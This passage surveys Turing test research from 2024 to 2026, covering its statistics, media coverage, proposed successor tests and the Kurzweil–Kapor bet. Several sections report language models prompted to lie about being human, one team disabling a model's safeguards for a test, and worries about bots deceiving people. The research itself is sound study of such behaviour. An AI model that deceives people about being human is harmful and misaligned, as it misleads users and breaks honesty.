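The students were better judges than the Prolific participants with nearly every kind of question. They may have benefited because the human foils were students at the same university, who could be expected to know the latest slang and the best places for lunch. Even so, they picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human over a fellow student in 69% of games.

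### What a score near 50% can show

Under Jones and Bergen's main criterion, a model passed if its win rate was not significantly below 50%. A model is therefore more likely to pass in a small experiment, which has less chance of showing that judges can recognise it.

LLaMa with the persona illustrates the problem. It won 49 of its 108 games against students, or 45%, and this counted as a pass. The 95% interval is

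0.454 ± 1.96 × √(0.454 × 0.546 ÷ 108) = 0.454 ± 0.094

so the true win rate could be anywhere from 36% to 55%. At the lower end, the students would have been right in nearly two games out of three. If LLaMa's true win rate against students were 42%, a test of this size would miss the difference about half the time.

GPT-4.5 without the persona also benefited from a small sample. It won 42% of its 76 games on Prolific, which was not significantly below 50%. If it had won 42% of 254 games, the number that GPT-4.5 played with the persona, it would have failed, because chance alone would produce a score that low less than 1% of the time. Jones and Bergen didn't claim a pass for it, because it clearly failed with the students, but a team with only the Prolific data could have claimed one under the same rule.

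In a standard statistical test for equality, the experimenter first chooses a margin small enough not to matter, then shows that the whole confidence interval lies inside it. With a margin of five points, any win rate between 45% and 55% counts as equal to a human's. Even if a model scores exactly 50%, it must play about 385 games for the 95% interval to fit within that range. No system played that many games at either time limit.

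Including ELIZA partly solves this problem. It won only 23% of its games, so the judges were not choosing at random and the test, unlike Colby's in the 1970s, could detect a very poor imitator. But 23% is 27 points below 50%, and a test that detects a gap that large may still miss one of eight points.

GPT-4.5's result doesn't have this weakness. With the persona it won 185 of 254 games, with a 95% interval of 67% to 78%. A small sample can't explain a score so far above 50%, and neither can random guessing, which would pull the score towards 50%. But the score could reflect a bad habit shared by many of the judges, such as picking whichever partner wrote more casually.

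Turing's own standard sets no upper limit on a machine's score. With a score of 73%, however, the judges could evidently tell the two partners apart to some extent, since anyone who reversed all their verdicts would be right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that a model that beats people has, in one sense, failed a test of indistinguishability. They answer that people also differ in how human they seem, so if two real people competed, one of them might win most of the games.

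Jones and Bergen's explanation is that judges compare each partner with their own ideas of a human and an AI, and a program can fit their idea of a human better than a real person does. GPT-4.5 also had written advice on how to come across, which the human foils did not. Jones and Bergen suggest that the foils might have done as well if told to act like an introverted 19-year-old and use slang.

### Time, judges and personas

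The most common objection is that five minutes is too short. *A Rigorous Turing Test* reports that participants with no time limit took longer than five minutes in both of its games, and suggests that short limits explain the earlier passes. Jones and Bergen responded with the 15-minute experiment, which had 205 new participants from Prolific and 396 games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. Judges could not finish early, and the median conversation had 22 messages.

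Both language models passed again under the same criterion. GPT-5's 59% was borderline significantly above 50%, and LLaMa's 56% did not differ significantly from 50%. ELIZA fell to 17%.

In its August 2026 revision, *A Rigorous Turing Test* notes that the models passed by smaller margins than GPT-4.5 had, and that nobody can tell whether the extra time or the change of model was the reason. LLaMa was in both experiments with the same persona, so its results help separate the two explanations. Among Prolific participants, its win rate was 65% with five minutes and 56% with fifteen, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Chance alone would produce each of these drops about one time in ten. Together they suggest that extra time helps judges, but that fifteen minutes is not enough for them to identify LLaMa reliably. Jones and Bergen accept that tests of an hour or more might be harder to pass.

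The Canterbury team also warns that a program can use up a fixed time limit by writing long replies, which leaves the judge less time for questions. Jones and Bergen's limit of 300 characters per message would have prevented most of this.

Another objection is that the judges had no special training. Jones and Bergen point out that Turing's paper leaves open whether participants should be laypeople or experts. They also report no consistent advantage in their exit survey for people who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often. The survey is useful evidence about ordinary users, but participants rated their own knowledge, and the result may not hold for AI researchers who have spent years studying these models. The participants also had no stated reward for being right. Jones and Bergen recommend further tests with experts, with incentives, and with judges who have practised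 and received feedback.

The persona has attracted the most criticism. *A Rigorous Turing Test* compares the prompt in the 2024 two-party study, which told GPT-4 to be young, a bit sassy and bad at maths, with the character of Eugene Goostman. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on models that imitate particular individuals, calls Jones and Bergen's results "strongly prompt-dependent". If a model has to be told how to seem human, its results may be partly due to the people who wrote the prompt.

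Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions of some kind, and that ELIZA's were written entirely by humans. They add that a language model with no prompt would fail for the uninteresting reason that it would say it was an AI, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model, which would then need no prompt. These are good reasons to count the result as a pass for the model and prompt together. Jones and Bergen still think the models' failure with the shorter prompt is significant, because it suggests that the models could not work out for themselves how to seem human.

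The paper is less convincing on whether the models won through superficial tricks of style. It argues that such tricks alone can't be enough, because a model must seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with. But if judges treat slang and missing commas as signs of a human, a model told to write that way will beat many people who write carefully.

### A test in Finnish

In May 2026, Otto Segersven and Pentti Henttonen tested a newer model, ChatGPT 5.2, and changed two of the disputed features. Their preregistered three-party test in Finnish had no time limit, and the model wrote its own persona prompt (*Cultural Competence in Context*, 2026). They gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the experiment as the human participants and asked it to write a prompt that would let a language model play the part credibly. They added only an instruction to match the length of the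 human's answers.

The researchers expected the model to fail. Much less Finnish than English is available for training, and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language. In earlier research, even second-generation Finnish Somalis had found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

Of the 36 judges, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 had so little confidence that the authors counted them as undecided. The authors scored this with an identification ratio:

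(correct − incorrect) ÷ (correct + incorrect + undecided) = (17 − 16) ÷ 36 = 0.03

A ratio of 0 means judges do no better than chance, and 1 means they are always right. ChatGPT 5.2 passed because its ratio of 0.03 was not significantly different from 0.

Like LLaMa's, this pass depends on a null result, but from a third as many games. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from about −0.30 to 0.36. If nobody is undecided, a ratio of 0.36 means that judges are right 68% of the time, so the test can't rule out that Finnish judges would catch the model that often. The test also didn't include a weak program like ELIZA to check that the judges could detect any program at all.

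Removing the time limit made less difference than the length of the games suggests. They lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but judges asked only about five questions on average, and participants used much of the time to answer another judge's questions on the same screen. The experiment is more useful as evidence about personas, since it shows that a model can write a usable one from a plain description of the task. ChatGPT 5.2 seems to have done this, which GPT-4.5 could not do from the shorter prompt in 2025, although the two tests are too different to compare directly.

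The judges' explanations are the most informative part of the study. After each question they said which partner seemed human and why, which gave 178 separate verdicts. The authors sorted these by the kind of evidence the judge had used and calculated a ratio for each kind:

| Evidence the judge used | Verdicts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of how language models behave | 24 | 0.29 |
| Signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes | 73 | 0.14 |
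| Physical surroundings and situation | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |
| Language and style | 58 | −0.35 |

Judges who relied on style were wrong far more often than right. One asked both partners what advice they would give their ten-year-old self, then chose based on a missing comma and a colloquial word form. Half of the participants started with this kind of evidence. This is the clearest sign that, contrary to Jones and Bergen's argument, a model can win on style when judges trust style. The same judges did somewhat better than chance when they looked at other things, so the overall score near 0 seems to combine some real skill with a very misleading reliance on style.

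### Six tasks and 72,191 verdicts

In October 2026 Nature Human Behaviour published a much larger study of imitation, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI models on six tasks and showed them to 1,916 other people, who gave 72,191 verdicts. These judges generally saw a single answer or conversation and said whether it came from a human or a machine, without being able to ask anything. The researchers call the tests "Turing-like" for that reason.

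Three of the tasks used language: writing a caption for a picture, naming a word that another word brings to mind, and holding a conversation. The other three used vision: naming the main colour of an image, listing three things in it, and moving the eyes over it. In the last task judges looked at a record of where a person's gaze, or a model's simulated gaze, had gone. The September 2025 version of the paper, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, gives these results:

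| Task | Human answers recognised | Machine answers recognised | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions | 67% | 46% | 57% |
| Word association | 58% | 47% | 53% |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 57% |
| Main colour | 55% | 61% | 58% |
| Objects in an image | 53% | 63% | 58% |
| Eye movements | 63% | 50% | 57% |

An average of 50% would mean that judges could not tell the two apart. The authors conclude that current models are close to passing, which fairly describes the size of the gap. But the caption models failed by Jones and Bergen's criterion. Judges gave 22,680 verdicts on captions, and chance would essentially never produce an average of 57% over that many. ChatGPT 5.2 passed in Finland even though its judges' true accuracy could have been 68%. A pass rule based only on statistical significance is therefore stricter in larger studies.

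The figures in the table also combine strong and weak imitators, some of them quite old. When the team tested a single newer model, GPT-4o, on all six tasks, the averages ranged from 44% to 56%. The best imitator was sometimes a less capable model. Blenderbot, an older chatbot, passed for human in 67% of its conversations with another AI, while judges called conversations between two people human only 64% of the time. But when Blenderbot talked to people, its figure fell to 49%.

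Zhang and colleagues also tested 33 AI experts on the language tasks. The experts recognised machine answers more often than other judges, but were no better at recognising human ones. This gives some support to the objection to lay judges, though the experts could only read the answers. Giving lay judges feedback on practice trials produced small improvements that were not statistically significant.

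Judges did far better when they could ask questions. The team built a mobile app for a live three-party test in which a judge questioned a person and the model GPT-3.5-Turbo. The judges were right every time, even when the person tried to imitate a machine. This was partly because GPT-3.5-Turbo sometimes gave itself away, for example by apologising that it was an AI program and could not discuss politics. Those cases are weak evidence about how well the model can imitate a person.

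The team therefore repeated the test with LLaMA-3-70B, another Meta model, after disabling its safeguards. In 188 games with 28 participants, the judges were no longer always right. They did better in longer conversations, as did the judges in Jones and Bergen's longer games.

*GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) reports an experiment whose judges, like Colby's in 1972, only read transcripts. The conversations came from an earlier Turing test, and the judges judged GPT-4 to be human more often than the real people. People usually meet AI-written text as readers, so such tests may be better evidence about everyday deception than a live interrogation is, though they are weaker evidence about whether a model could withstand one.

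Zhang and colleagues trained simple statistical classifiers on labelled answers, and these beat the human judges on most tasks. The classifiers recognised 83% of machine captions, while people recognised 46%. Their advantage came partly from seeing thousands of examples. With only as many examples as people had received in practice, the caption classifier did worse than the human judges. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) has since turned 557 pairs of Jones and Bergen's conversations into a standard test for AI judges.

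*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put 17 people and 19 language models into group discussions where all participants judged whether the others were human, and people still sometimes mistook the models for humans. Speech was harder to imitate than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners were right about 73% of spoken dialogues overall, and about 84% of those between a human and a machine. Nine AI models that judged the same dialogues averaged 45% accuracy, and several of them classified nearly everything as human.

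## How the language-model results were received

Jones and Bergen posted their three-party results online on 31 March 2025, and a journal published them on 19 May 2026. News outlets reported GPT-4.5's 73% win rate as new both times, and several said an AI had passed the Turing test for the first time. Researchers disagreed about whether GPT-4.5 had passed and what a pass would mean.

### One result, reported twice

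In June 2024 Live Science covered Jones and Bergen's two-party test, and Slashdot repeated the story under the headline *GPT-4 Has Passed the Turing Test, Researchers Claim*. The following spring, Live Science published *GPT-4.5 is the first AI model to pass an authentic Turing test*, which reconciled the two claims by explaining that earlier models had passed only when judges talked to them alone. Shein (2025), in *OpenAI Model Fools People Into Thinking It's Human 73% of Exchanges*, wrote that GPT-4.5 had "definitively beaten" the test. The Independent's *AI model passes Turing Test 'better than a human'* was unusual in telling readers that other programs had beaten the test before.

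Jones and Bergen claimed in their preprint to be the first to show a machine passing a standard three-party test, but they left "first" out of the journal abstract. The press release from their university, UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, still announced "the first empirical evidence" that a modern AI system can pass the Turing test. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, repeated the claim two days later. Neuroscience News' *Advanced AI Passes the Turing Test for the First Time* reprinted most of the press release, followed by the journal abstract, which no longer made the claim.

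The university also called the study the first rigorous test of language models by Turing's method. This claim is doubtful because Temtsin and colleagues had already published their careful three-party test, which GPT-4-Turbo failed.

The technology site BGR reported the same preprint as news twice. *GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test, according to a new study* (2025) appeared two days after the preprint and mentioned that the researchers had submitted it to a journal. *Study Shows AI Can Pass The Turing Test More Reliably Than Humans* (Bradley, 2026) appeared in June 2026, three weeks after the journal published the study, but described it as "a new paper" and linked to the preprint. Bradley was more cautious than the first article and warned that the test is subjective and gives only a yes-or-no result.

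Two days later the story reached Ukraine. InternetUA's *73% людей не розпізнали ШІ* ("73% of people did not recognise the AI", 2026) puts nearly the same warning in quotation marks and attributes it to the scientists, apparently turning a reporter's caveat into a statement by the researchers. Both articles describe the five-minute games from 2025, although the main new evidence in the journal version came from the 15-minute games. By October a newsletter article, Popular AI's *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (2026), was dating GPT-4.5's pass to "a 2026 study".

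### How much attention it got

There is little evidence of how the results were received. In November 2025, Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* said that GPT-4.5's pass had "barely made the news". Its writer, Deni Ellis Béchard, thought this was because people had already adopted a more demanding idea of machine intelligence. The same month, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) said that when "the popular conception of the Turing test went whooshing by", daily life went on. OpenAI didn't specify the experiment or when the milestone was reached. According to Windows Central, its chief executive, Sam Altman, later proposed agreeing that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can, "kinda went whooshing by" as well.

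There are some signs that these impressions are exaggerated. Hot Air's *A Chatbot Has Passed a Critical Test For Human-Like Intelligence. Now What?* (2025) quotes an article that mentions "several headlines over the past week", and Gary Marcus complained that X was full of posts about the result. The Week labelled its June 2026 report "under the radar", although other outlets had been covering the journal version for nearly three weeks. In that report, *AI models have passed the Turing test*, Rao (2026) treated the pass as a significant and troubling development.

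After the Eugene Goostman announcement in 2014, daily views of Wikipedia's article on the Turing test rose to more than twenty times their usual level. Béchard and OpenAI offer no comparable figure for 2025, and their remarks don't show what the public believed. Many people may never have heard of the result, or may have found it unsurprising after more than two years of using chatbots.

### The case for general intelligence

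In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* that language models already have general intelligence. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) begins with Turing's paper and GPT-4.5's 73% result in a Turing test. One of the four, the linguist Leon Bergen, works at the university where Benjamin Bergen, a different person, ran the experiments.

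Their argument doesn't depend much on the Turing test. According to a University of California article by Erika Johnson, they sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest, which they call the Turing-test level, is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans make. They argue that the best models have reached the expert tier, and that this is already more than anyone demands of a person.

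They reason that people judge each other's intelligence from behaviour alone, so it would be unfair to ask more of a machine. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes their concession that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary". They think people can still recognise clear cases, since humans have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't.

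In the comments below that article, the philosopher Tim Maudlin returned to Ned Block's argument that a look-up table could converse without intelligence. Maudlin thinks the table's impossible size doesn't matter in principle, and adds that language models now show that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being so large. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

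Maudlin's comparison with fruit is more persuasive. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that a piece of fruit was grown, but a glance is not enough if the shopper knows that many people have been making imitation fruit. Similarly, someone who knows that engineers built a system to produce humanlike text should be slower to infer intelligence from the text. Chen and colleagues point out that people would call an alien intelligent if it talked to them by radio, even if it had no body. Maudlin answers that an alien would presumably have evolved, much as people did, so its behaviour would be better evidence of intelligence.

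The comparison works best against the Turing test result, because the persona prompt told GPT-4.5 to seem human. It works less well against a correct solution to a new olympiad problem, because the solution is correct whatever produced it. Chen and colleagues' case therefore depends little on the 73% result.

Other philosophers attacked the definition. Daniel Story noted that the comment starts from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but then dismisses tasks that need a body as "an anthropocentric bias". A standard based on humans is already anthropocentric. Chen and colleagues use the example of Stephen Hawking, whose physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence, but this doesn't answer Story's complaint, which is about consistency. Will Conner objected to how Chen and colleagues treat goals. They compare a language model to the Oracle of Delphi, which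 needed only to answer questions correctly when asked. Conner thinks general intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations, and that they needed to argue against this view in more detail.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that many experts disagree with them. They cite a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of leading researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey was almost a year old when they cited it and was about future progress, so it doesn't show what those researchers thought of the models available in 2026. Chen and colleagues also criticise sceptics who always predict failure just beyond what AI can currently do, writing that hypotheses that "retreat before each new success" are a form of dogma.

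### Humanlikeness and lying

Benjamin Bergen draws a more limited conclusion from his own experiment. In UC San Diego's press release, he argues that AI already answers many questions faster and more accurately than people do, so the Turing test is increasingly measuring "humanlikeness" rather than brainpower. The models won by making humanlike mistakes, and Bergen doubts that Turing had this kind of intelligence in mind. Turing did expect some humanlike mistakes, though, since the witness in his sample questions gets a sum wrong.

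Bergen and Jones have changed their interpretation of the result only slightly. In 2025, Jones wrote on X that whether language models are intelligent was "a very complicated question" and that the result was one piece of evidence among many, The Independent reported. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, goes a little further, saying the results raise questions about how well the test measures intelligence.

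Jones now stresses deception. "The Turing test is a game about lying for the models," he says in the press release, and he thinks they are very good at it. He warns people to be less confident that a stranger online is human. Bergen worries about bots that persuade people to give up their social security numbers or vote for a particular party. These concerns don't depend on whether the models understand anything. The models lied because their prompts told them to, so the games show that a model can deceive people, but not how often it would do so without being asked.

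*RogueAI* (2026) turns this interpretation into a detective game in which a player has a limited number of turns to question two AI agents and detect deception. It also states that few researchers regard passing the imitation game as evidence of intelligence "in any robust sense". Chen and colleagues are among the exceptions, but they treat it as the lowest tier of evidence.

### Low bars and gullible judges

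In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, Marcus says he thinks the experiment set the bar "artificially low", because fooling ordinary people for a few minutes is much easier than fooling "a trained judge for hours". He also says he wouldn't care much about a stronger result, because the test measures human gullibility.

The 15-minute games partly answer the first objection, although Jones and Bergen agree that tests with longer conversations and expert judges are still needed. Segersven and Henttonen add that the earlier passes all came from tests in English, with participants in the United States and elaborate prompts written by researchers. They argue that the outcome of a Turing test depends on more than the model. Their own test, in Finnish, changed all three conditions. ChatGPT 5.2 still passed, but the test had only 36 judges.

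Marcus also writes that ChatGPT without a persona lost to ELIZA. That was true of GPT-4o, but it scored 21% to ELIZA's 23%, a difference that chance could easily produce. GPT-4.5 without a persona scored 36%.

His second objection predates these experiments. In 2014 he called Eugene Goostman's success a sign of how easily people are fooled, and he quotes Pat Hayes and Kenneth Ford, who wrote in 1995 that passing the test "is not a sensible goal for Artificial Intelligence". Marcus had also used both objections against Altman in *Just now, from Sam Altman himself*, before GPT-4.5 existed. He pointed out that ELIZA had beaten GPT-3.5 in Jones and Bergen's 2023 study and that humans were still ahead, and asked, "But honestly, who cares?" The Oxford philosopher Peter Millican makes a milder version of the argument in Communications of the ACM, saying that ELIZA showed that people are much easier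 to deceive than anyone had thought, and that this "somewhat" undermines the test.

Jones and Bergen's judges rejected ELIZA in 77% of its games but chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73%. Judges who believed everything would have found both partners convincing and had to guess, giving a win rate of about 50%. GPT-4.5 could reach 73% only if judges had a definite but mistaken idea of how a human writes, so "gullible" does not quite describe them.

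Marcus concludes that the result "hardly matters". This follows if the purpose is to measure progress towards intelligent machines. But a researcher who wants to find out whether criminals could use a language model to impersonate people needs to measure the judges' mistakes.

### Proposed replacements

In September 2026, *The Turing test is no longer fit for purpose*, an article in The Skeptic, asked why people still treat the test as a "magical talisman". Several researchers had already proposed replacements, but their ideas of what should count as passing were very different.

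Marcus's candidate, which he first proposed in 2014, is a comprehension challenge. A machine would watch a television programme and answer questions about it, such as who is lying to whom in *Succession* and why. The examiners would constantly need new questions, because people post analyses of popular programmes within hours, and they might have to score the answers by hand. Marcus estimates the cost at $25 million to $50 million. He compares the machine with a person watching for the first time, but he doesn't specify how close the machine's score must come to the person's.

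Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, proposed a "modern Turing test" in 2023, in which an AI starts with $100,000 and has to make $1 million. Fortune (2023) lists the steps as inventing a product, planning an online business, finding manufacturers and putting the product on sale. According to Information Age, Suleyman wanted to know whether a machine could have "a meaningful impact in the world", not whether it was intelligent.

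There are several versions of this test, although the dollar amounts make it look precise. Analytics India Magazine quotes an instruction to "make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months". In The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test*, the target is $1 million of profit. Agarwal (2026), in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*, quotes a version from January 2026 that requires the AI to act legally but doesn't mention a web platform or a time limit.

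Suppose an AI starts with $100,000, sells goods for $1 million and spends $700,000 doing it. It makes a profit of $300,000 and ends with $400,000. It would pass if "make $1 million" refers to sales, but fail if it refers to profit or the final balance.

Hackaday objected that most people would fail Suleyman's test, while a simple script that picked mutual funds could pass given enough time. At a return of 7% a year, $100,000 takes about 34 years to become $1 million. The script would therefore fail under a limit of a few months but could pass under the January 2026 wording.

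Luck is harder to exclude. A gambler who starts with $100,000 and bets at fair odds until the money is gone or reaches $1 million has a one-in-ten chance of success. If ten AI agents did this independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is 65% (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>). Unless the organisers limit the number of attempts and the kinds of business allowed, a developer could pass by trying often enough.

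In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposes the Turing-AGI Test, which keeps the judge from Turing's test but replaces the conversation with work. The subject, either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a browser and video-calling software. The judge designs several days of work, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking real calls with regular feedback. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

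Ng complains that companies set a low standard for AGI and then announce that it is close, which misleads students choosing careers and executives choosing investments. He also thinks developers end up tuning their models to any published set of questions, so he wants judges to invent tasks that nobody has seen in advance. If every system failed such a test, he would welcome the result because it would reduce the hype.

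Ng's pass criterion still needs a lot of work. He doesn't say how to measure whether two people did a job equally well, how to choose the skilled human, or whether the judge knows which subject is the AI. He also doesn't say how many jobs the AI must do. Suppose it can match skilled people in 80% of the jobs that can be done remotely. If one judge picks a job at random, the AI has an 80% chance of passing. If ten judges each pick one at random and the AI has to match a person in all ten, its chance falls to about 11% (0.8<sup>10</sup>). Judges who looked for its weaknesses, as Turing's judge was supposed to do, could make it fail every time.

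In August 2026 José Hernández-Orallo and six co-authors proposed dropping the comparison with humans altogether. Their Science article, "The next Turing tests", argues that the field abandoned Turing's test as a formal benchmark years ago but that the test's focus on human-like intelligence still shapes discussion of AGI. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from a Cambridge research centre, describes the three approaches they recommend instead. Under "diversity", evaluators would ask whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role. Under "partnership", they would ask whether working with it helps people think or makes them dependent and less skilled. Under "systemicity", they would study its wider and longer-term effects on different communities.

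The summary gives no pass mark for any of these, so nobody can announce a first pass and start another argument like the one over GPT-4.5. But a hospital deciding whether to keep using an AI system would still have to set its own limit. It could measure whether its radiologists had become worse at reading scans unaided after a year of working with the system, but it would have to decide how much worse was too much.

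## Milestones written into agreements: the Kurzweil–Kapor bet and the OpenAI–Microsoft AGI clause

Most people who proposed a successor to the Turing test left its pass mark vague. Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor had to specify one for the original test, because in 2002 they bet $20,000 on whether a machine would pass it by the end of 2029. For OpenAI and Microsoft, billions of dollars depended on a different milestone, the arrival of AGI. They changed the criteria for reaching it several times before dropping the milestone from their contract.

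### A bet on 2029

Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly had just founded Long Bets to track wagers like this one, for decades if necessary. They hoped to make people accountable for their forecasts. As Wired's *Wanna Bet?* put it, people rarely revisit old predictions except to take credit for the ones that came true. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

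Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) published their reasons alongside the bet in *Bet 1*. Kapor argued that people learn mainly from experience and never write down most of what they know, so a machine that learned from books would lack that knowledge. He also argued that a computer without a body or feelings could not fool "a smart judge bent on exposing it". Kurzweil expected engineers to work out the brain's methods and copy them, and thought that no set of tricks could pass a properly designed test without human-level intelligence.

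Neither Kurzweil nor Kapor foresaw how machines would learn to converse. Language models learned mostly from text, an approach Kapor thought would fail, and building them did not require the brain scanning Kurzweil expected.

### The rules of 2002

*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor, or their nominees, take two of the seats and choose a third member whose views lie between theirs. If they can't agree, the foundation chooses. The committee then picks three judges and three human foils, who must be strangers to the judges.

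In each trial, every judge interviews four candidates (the computer and the three foils) by text message for two hours each. That is eight hours per judge and 24 hours per trial. A session has at least three trials, so it takes at least 72 hours of interviews. All four candidates try to seem human, and any of them may lie.

The computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges must call it human.
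- Each judge ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed the median ranks of at least two of the three foils.

The ranking guards against credulous judges. A judge who calls all four candidates human counts as fooled, but still has to rank the computer against real people. The ranking condition is also stricter than the Loebner committee's 1991 rule, which required a program to match only one human. If the judges assigned the ranks at random, the computer would still meet the condition 9 times in 16, slightly more than half because ties count in its favour.

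The committee members, judges and foils must all be "Human", meaning a biological person, as people understood the term in 2001, whose intelligence no machine has enhanced. The definition rules out neural implants, genetic enhancement beyond the level of 2001, and enhancement by an external computer. Read literally, the last condition might exclude anyone who uses a chatbot to help them think at work. The committee would more likely treat it as a ban on outside help during the interviews. Even that could handicap the judges, since Zhang and colleagues' classifiers were much better than people at recognising machine-written captions.

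Kurzweil and Kapor can change the rules only if both agree, and only on one of four grounds:

- The rules contradict themselves.
- They don't fit Turing's intent, which the two men take to be determining human-level intelligence in a machine.
- They are unfair.
- They are infeasible to carry out.

"Unfair" could cover almost anything, and scholars still argue about what Turing intended, so the real protection is that Kurzweil and Kapor can each veto a change. If either becomes unavailable, the power passes to the committee, where the middle member could have the deciding vote.

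Kurzweil, his nominee or another committee member can call for a session before 2029 but must find the money for it. The foundation does not have to hold more than two of these early sessions.

### What three judges can measure

Suppose each judge independently calls the computer human with probability *p*. The computer fools exactly two judges with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) and all three with probability *p*³. Its chance of fooling at least two is therefore

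3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

If *p* is 1/3, this comes to 0.26, so a computer that two judges in three would catch still meets the first condition about one time in four. If *p* is 0.73, the chance is 0.82, so a computer that fools nearly three-quarters of judges fails almost one time in five. In Jones and Bergen's 2024 two-party test, judges called human partners human 67% of the time. At that rate, a real person would also fail to convince at least two of three judges about a quarter of the time.

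Three judges are too few to measure how convincing a machine is. If exactly two of them call it human, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate of fooling judges runs from 9% to 99%. The long interviews give each judge far more to go on, but they don't make up for the small number of judges.

Repeating the trial would help, but the rules include no method for combining the results. They set two conditions for passing and require at least three trials, without specifying how many of the trials the computer has to pass. The table gives its chances of meeting the first condition under three possible rules, if the trials are independent:

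| Chance of fooling each judge | One trial | At least one of three trials | At least two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 26% | 59% | 17% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 50% | 13% |
| 73% | 82% | 99% | 92% | 55% |

A computer that fools a third of judges has between a 2% and a 59% chance of passing, depending on a rule the committee has not yet written. Extra sessions also help the computer, because Kurzweil wins if it passes just one. If it must succeed in two trials out of three, it has a 17% chance of passing a single session but a 42% chance of passing at least one of three sessions.

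The 73% that Jones and Bergen reported for GPT-4.5 can't be used as an estimate of *p* in the formula, even if the other conditions were the same, because their judges had to pick one of two partners as the human. In the bet, the judge gives a separate verdict on each of four candidates and can call all of them human or all of them machines.

The conditions would also be very different. Jones and Bergen's judges split five minutes between two conversations, while a judge in the bet spends two hours with each candidate. LLaMa's win rate was already lower in the 15-minute games, and nobody knows how far it would fall in two hours. Kapor or his nominee also helps choose the judges, and will presumably want people who know how to expose a machine.

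The judges' verdicts might not be independent either, since all three interview the same computer and the same foils. A persona that fools one judge may well fool the others, and a dull foil may seem less human to all three. If the judges always agreed, the computer would fool at least two of them as often as it fooled any one of them, so the 0.26 would rise to 0.33 and the 0.82 would fall to 0.73.

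### Where the bet stands

In April 2026 the Long Bets page still named no winner. When the foundation asked in 2014 whether Eugene Goostman had settled the bet, Kapor answered "Not at all", according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and Kurzweil also rejected the claim. The bet is unusually resistant to announcements because no other laboratory's test can decide it. For the same reason, a machine could become good enough to pass without anyone finding out until 2029.

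Forecasters have disagreed about who will win. On Metaculus, which pools forecasts, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) stood at 85% in Kurzweil's favour at the end of October 2025, with 525 forecasters. On Manifold, where people bet play money, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60% in July 2025. By November, another Manifold market put the chance of an AI passing the Long Bets version by the end of 2029 at 52%, according to *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*.

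Metaculus forecasters don't seem to agree among themselves either. In October 2025, the estimate from 175 forecasters for Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was 10 May 2029. If they thought a pass by that date was as likely as not, they gave only a little more than a 50% chance of one by the end of 2029. This is hard to reconcile with 85% for the bet, unless the two groups of forecasters were very different or thought the bet's rules were much easier.

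Some of the doubt is about whether anyone will run a suitable test. In Manifold's *AGI When?* market, traders bet on the year in which an AI capable of passing a high-quality, adversarial Turing test will exist. The expected year was 2032 in a copy from December 2025 and 2046 in May 2026. AI didn't get worse in between, but the expected year is an average that includes bets on 2049, which traders use to mean "2049 or later", so it can jump if more of them decide that nobody will build or test such a machine.

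One trader argued that nobody would, because the computer has to lie about being human for hours and nobody will ever train an AI to lie that well. Developers usually train their models to admit what they are, so the best available model might fail for that reason alone. Kurzweil saw part of this problem in 2002, when he wrote that the machine would need a fictional life history and that most humans could not invent a fully convincing one.

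The trader probably overstates the difficulty. A persona prompt was enough to make GPT-4.5 claim to be human, and Zhang and colleagues disabled the safeguards on a LLaMA model for their own test. Whoever calls for a session also chooses the computer, so Kurzweil could enter an open model retrained to pose as a person. That model might not be the most capable one, and keeping a false life story consistent through two hours of hostile questions is much harder than using slang for five minutes. The trader also thought that one of the men might concede without a test, either Kurzweil because no suitable model would pretend to be human or Kapor because he was convinced that AI could pass.

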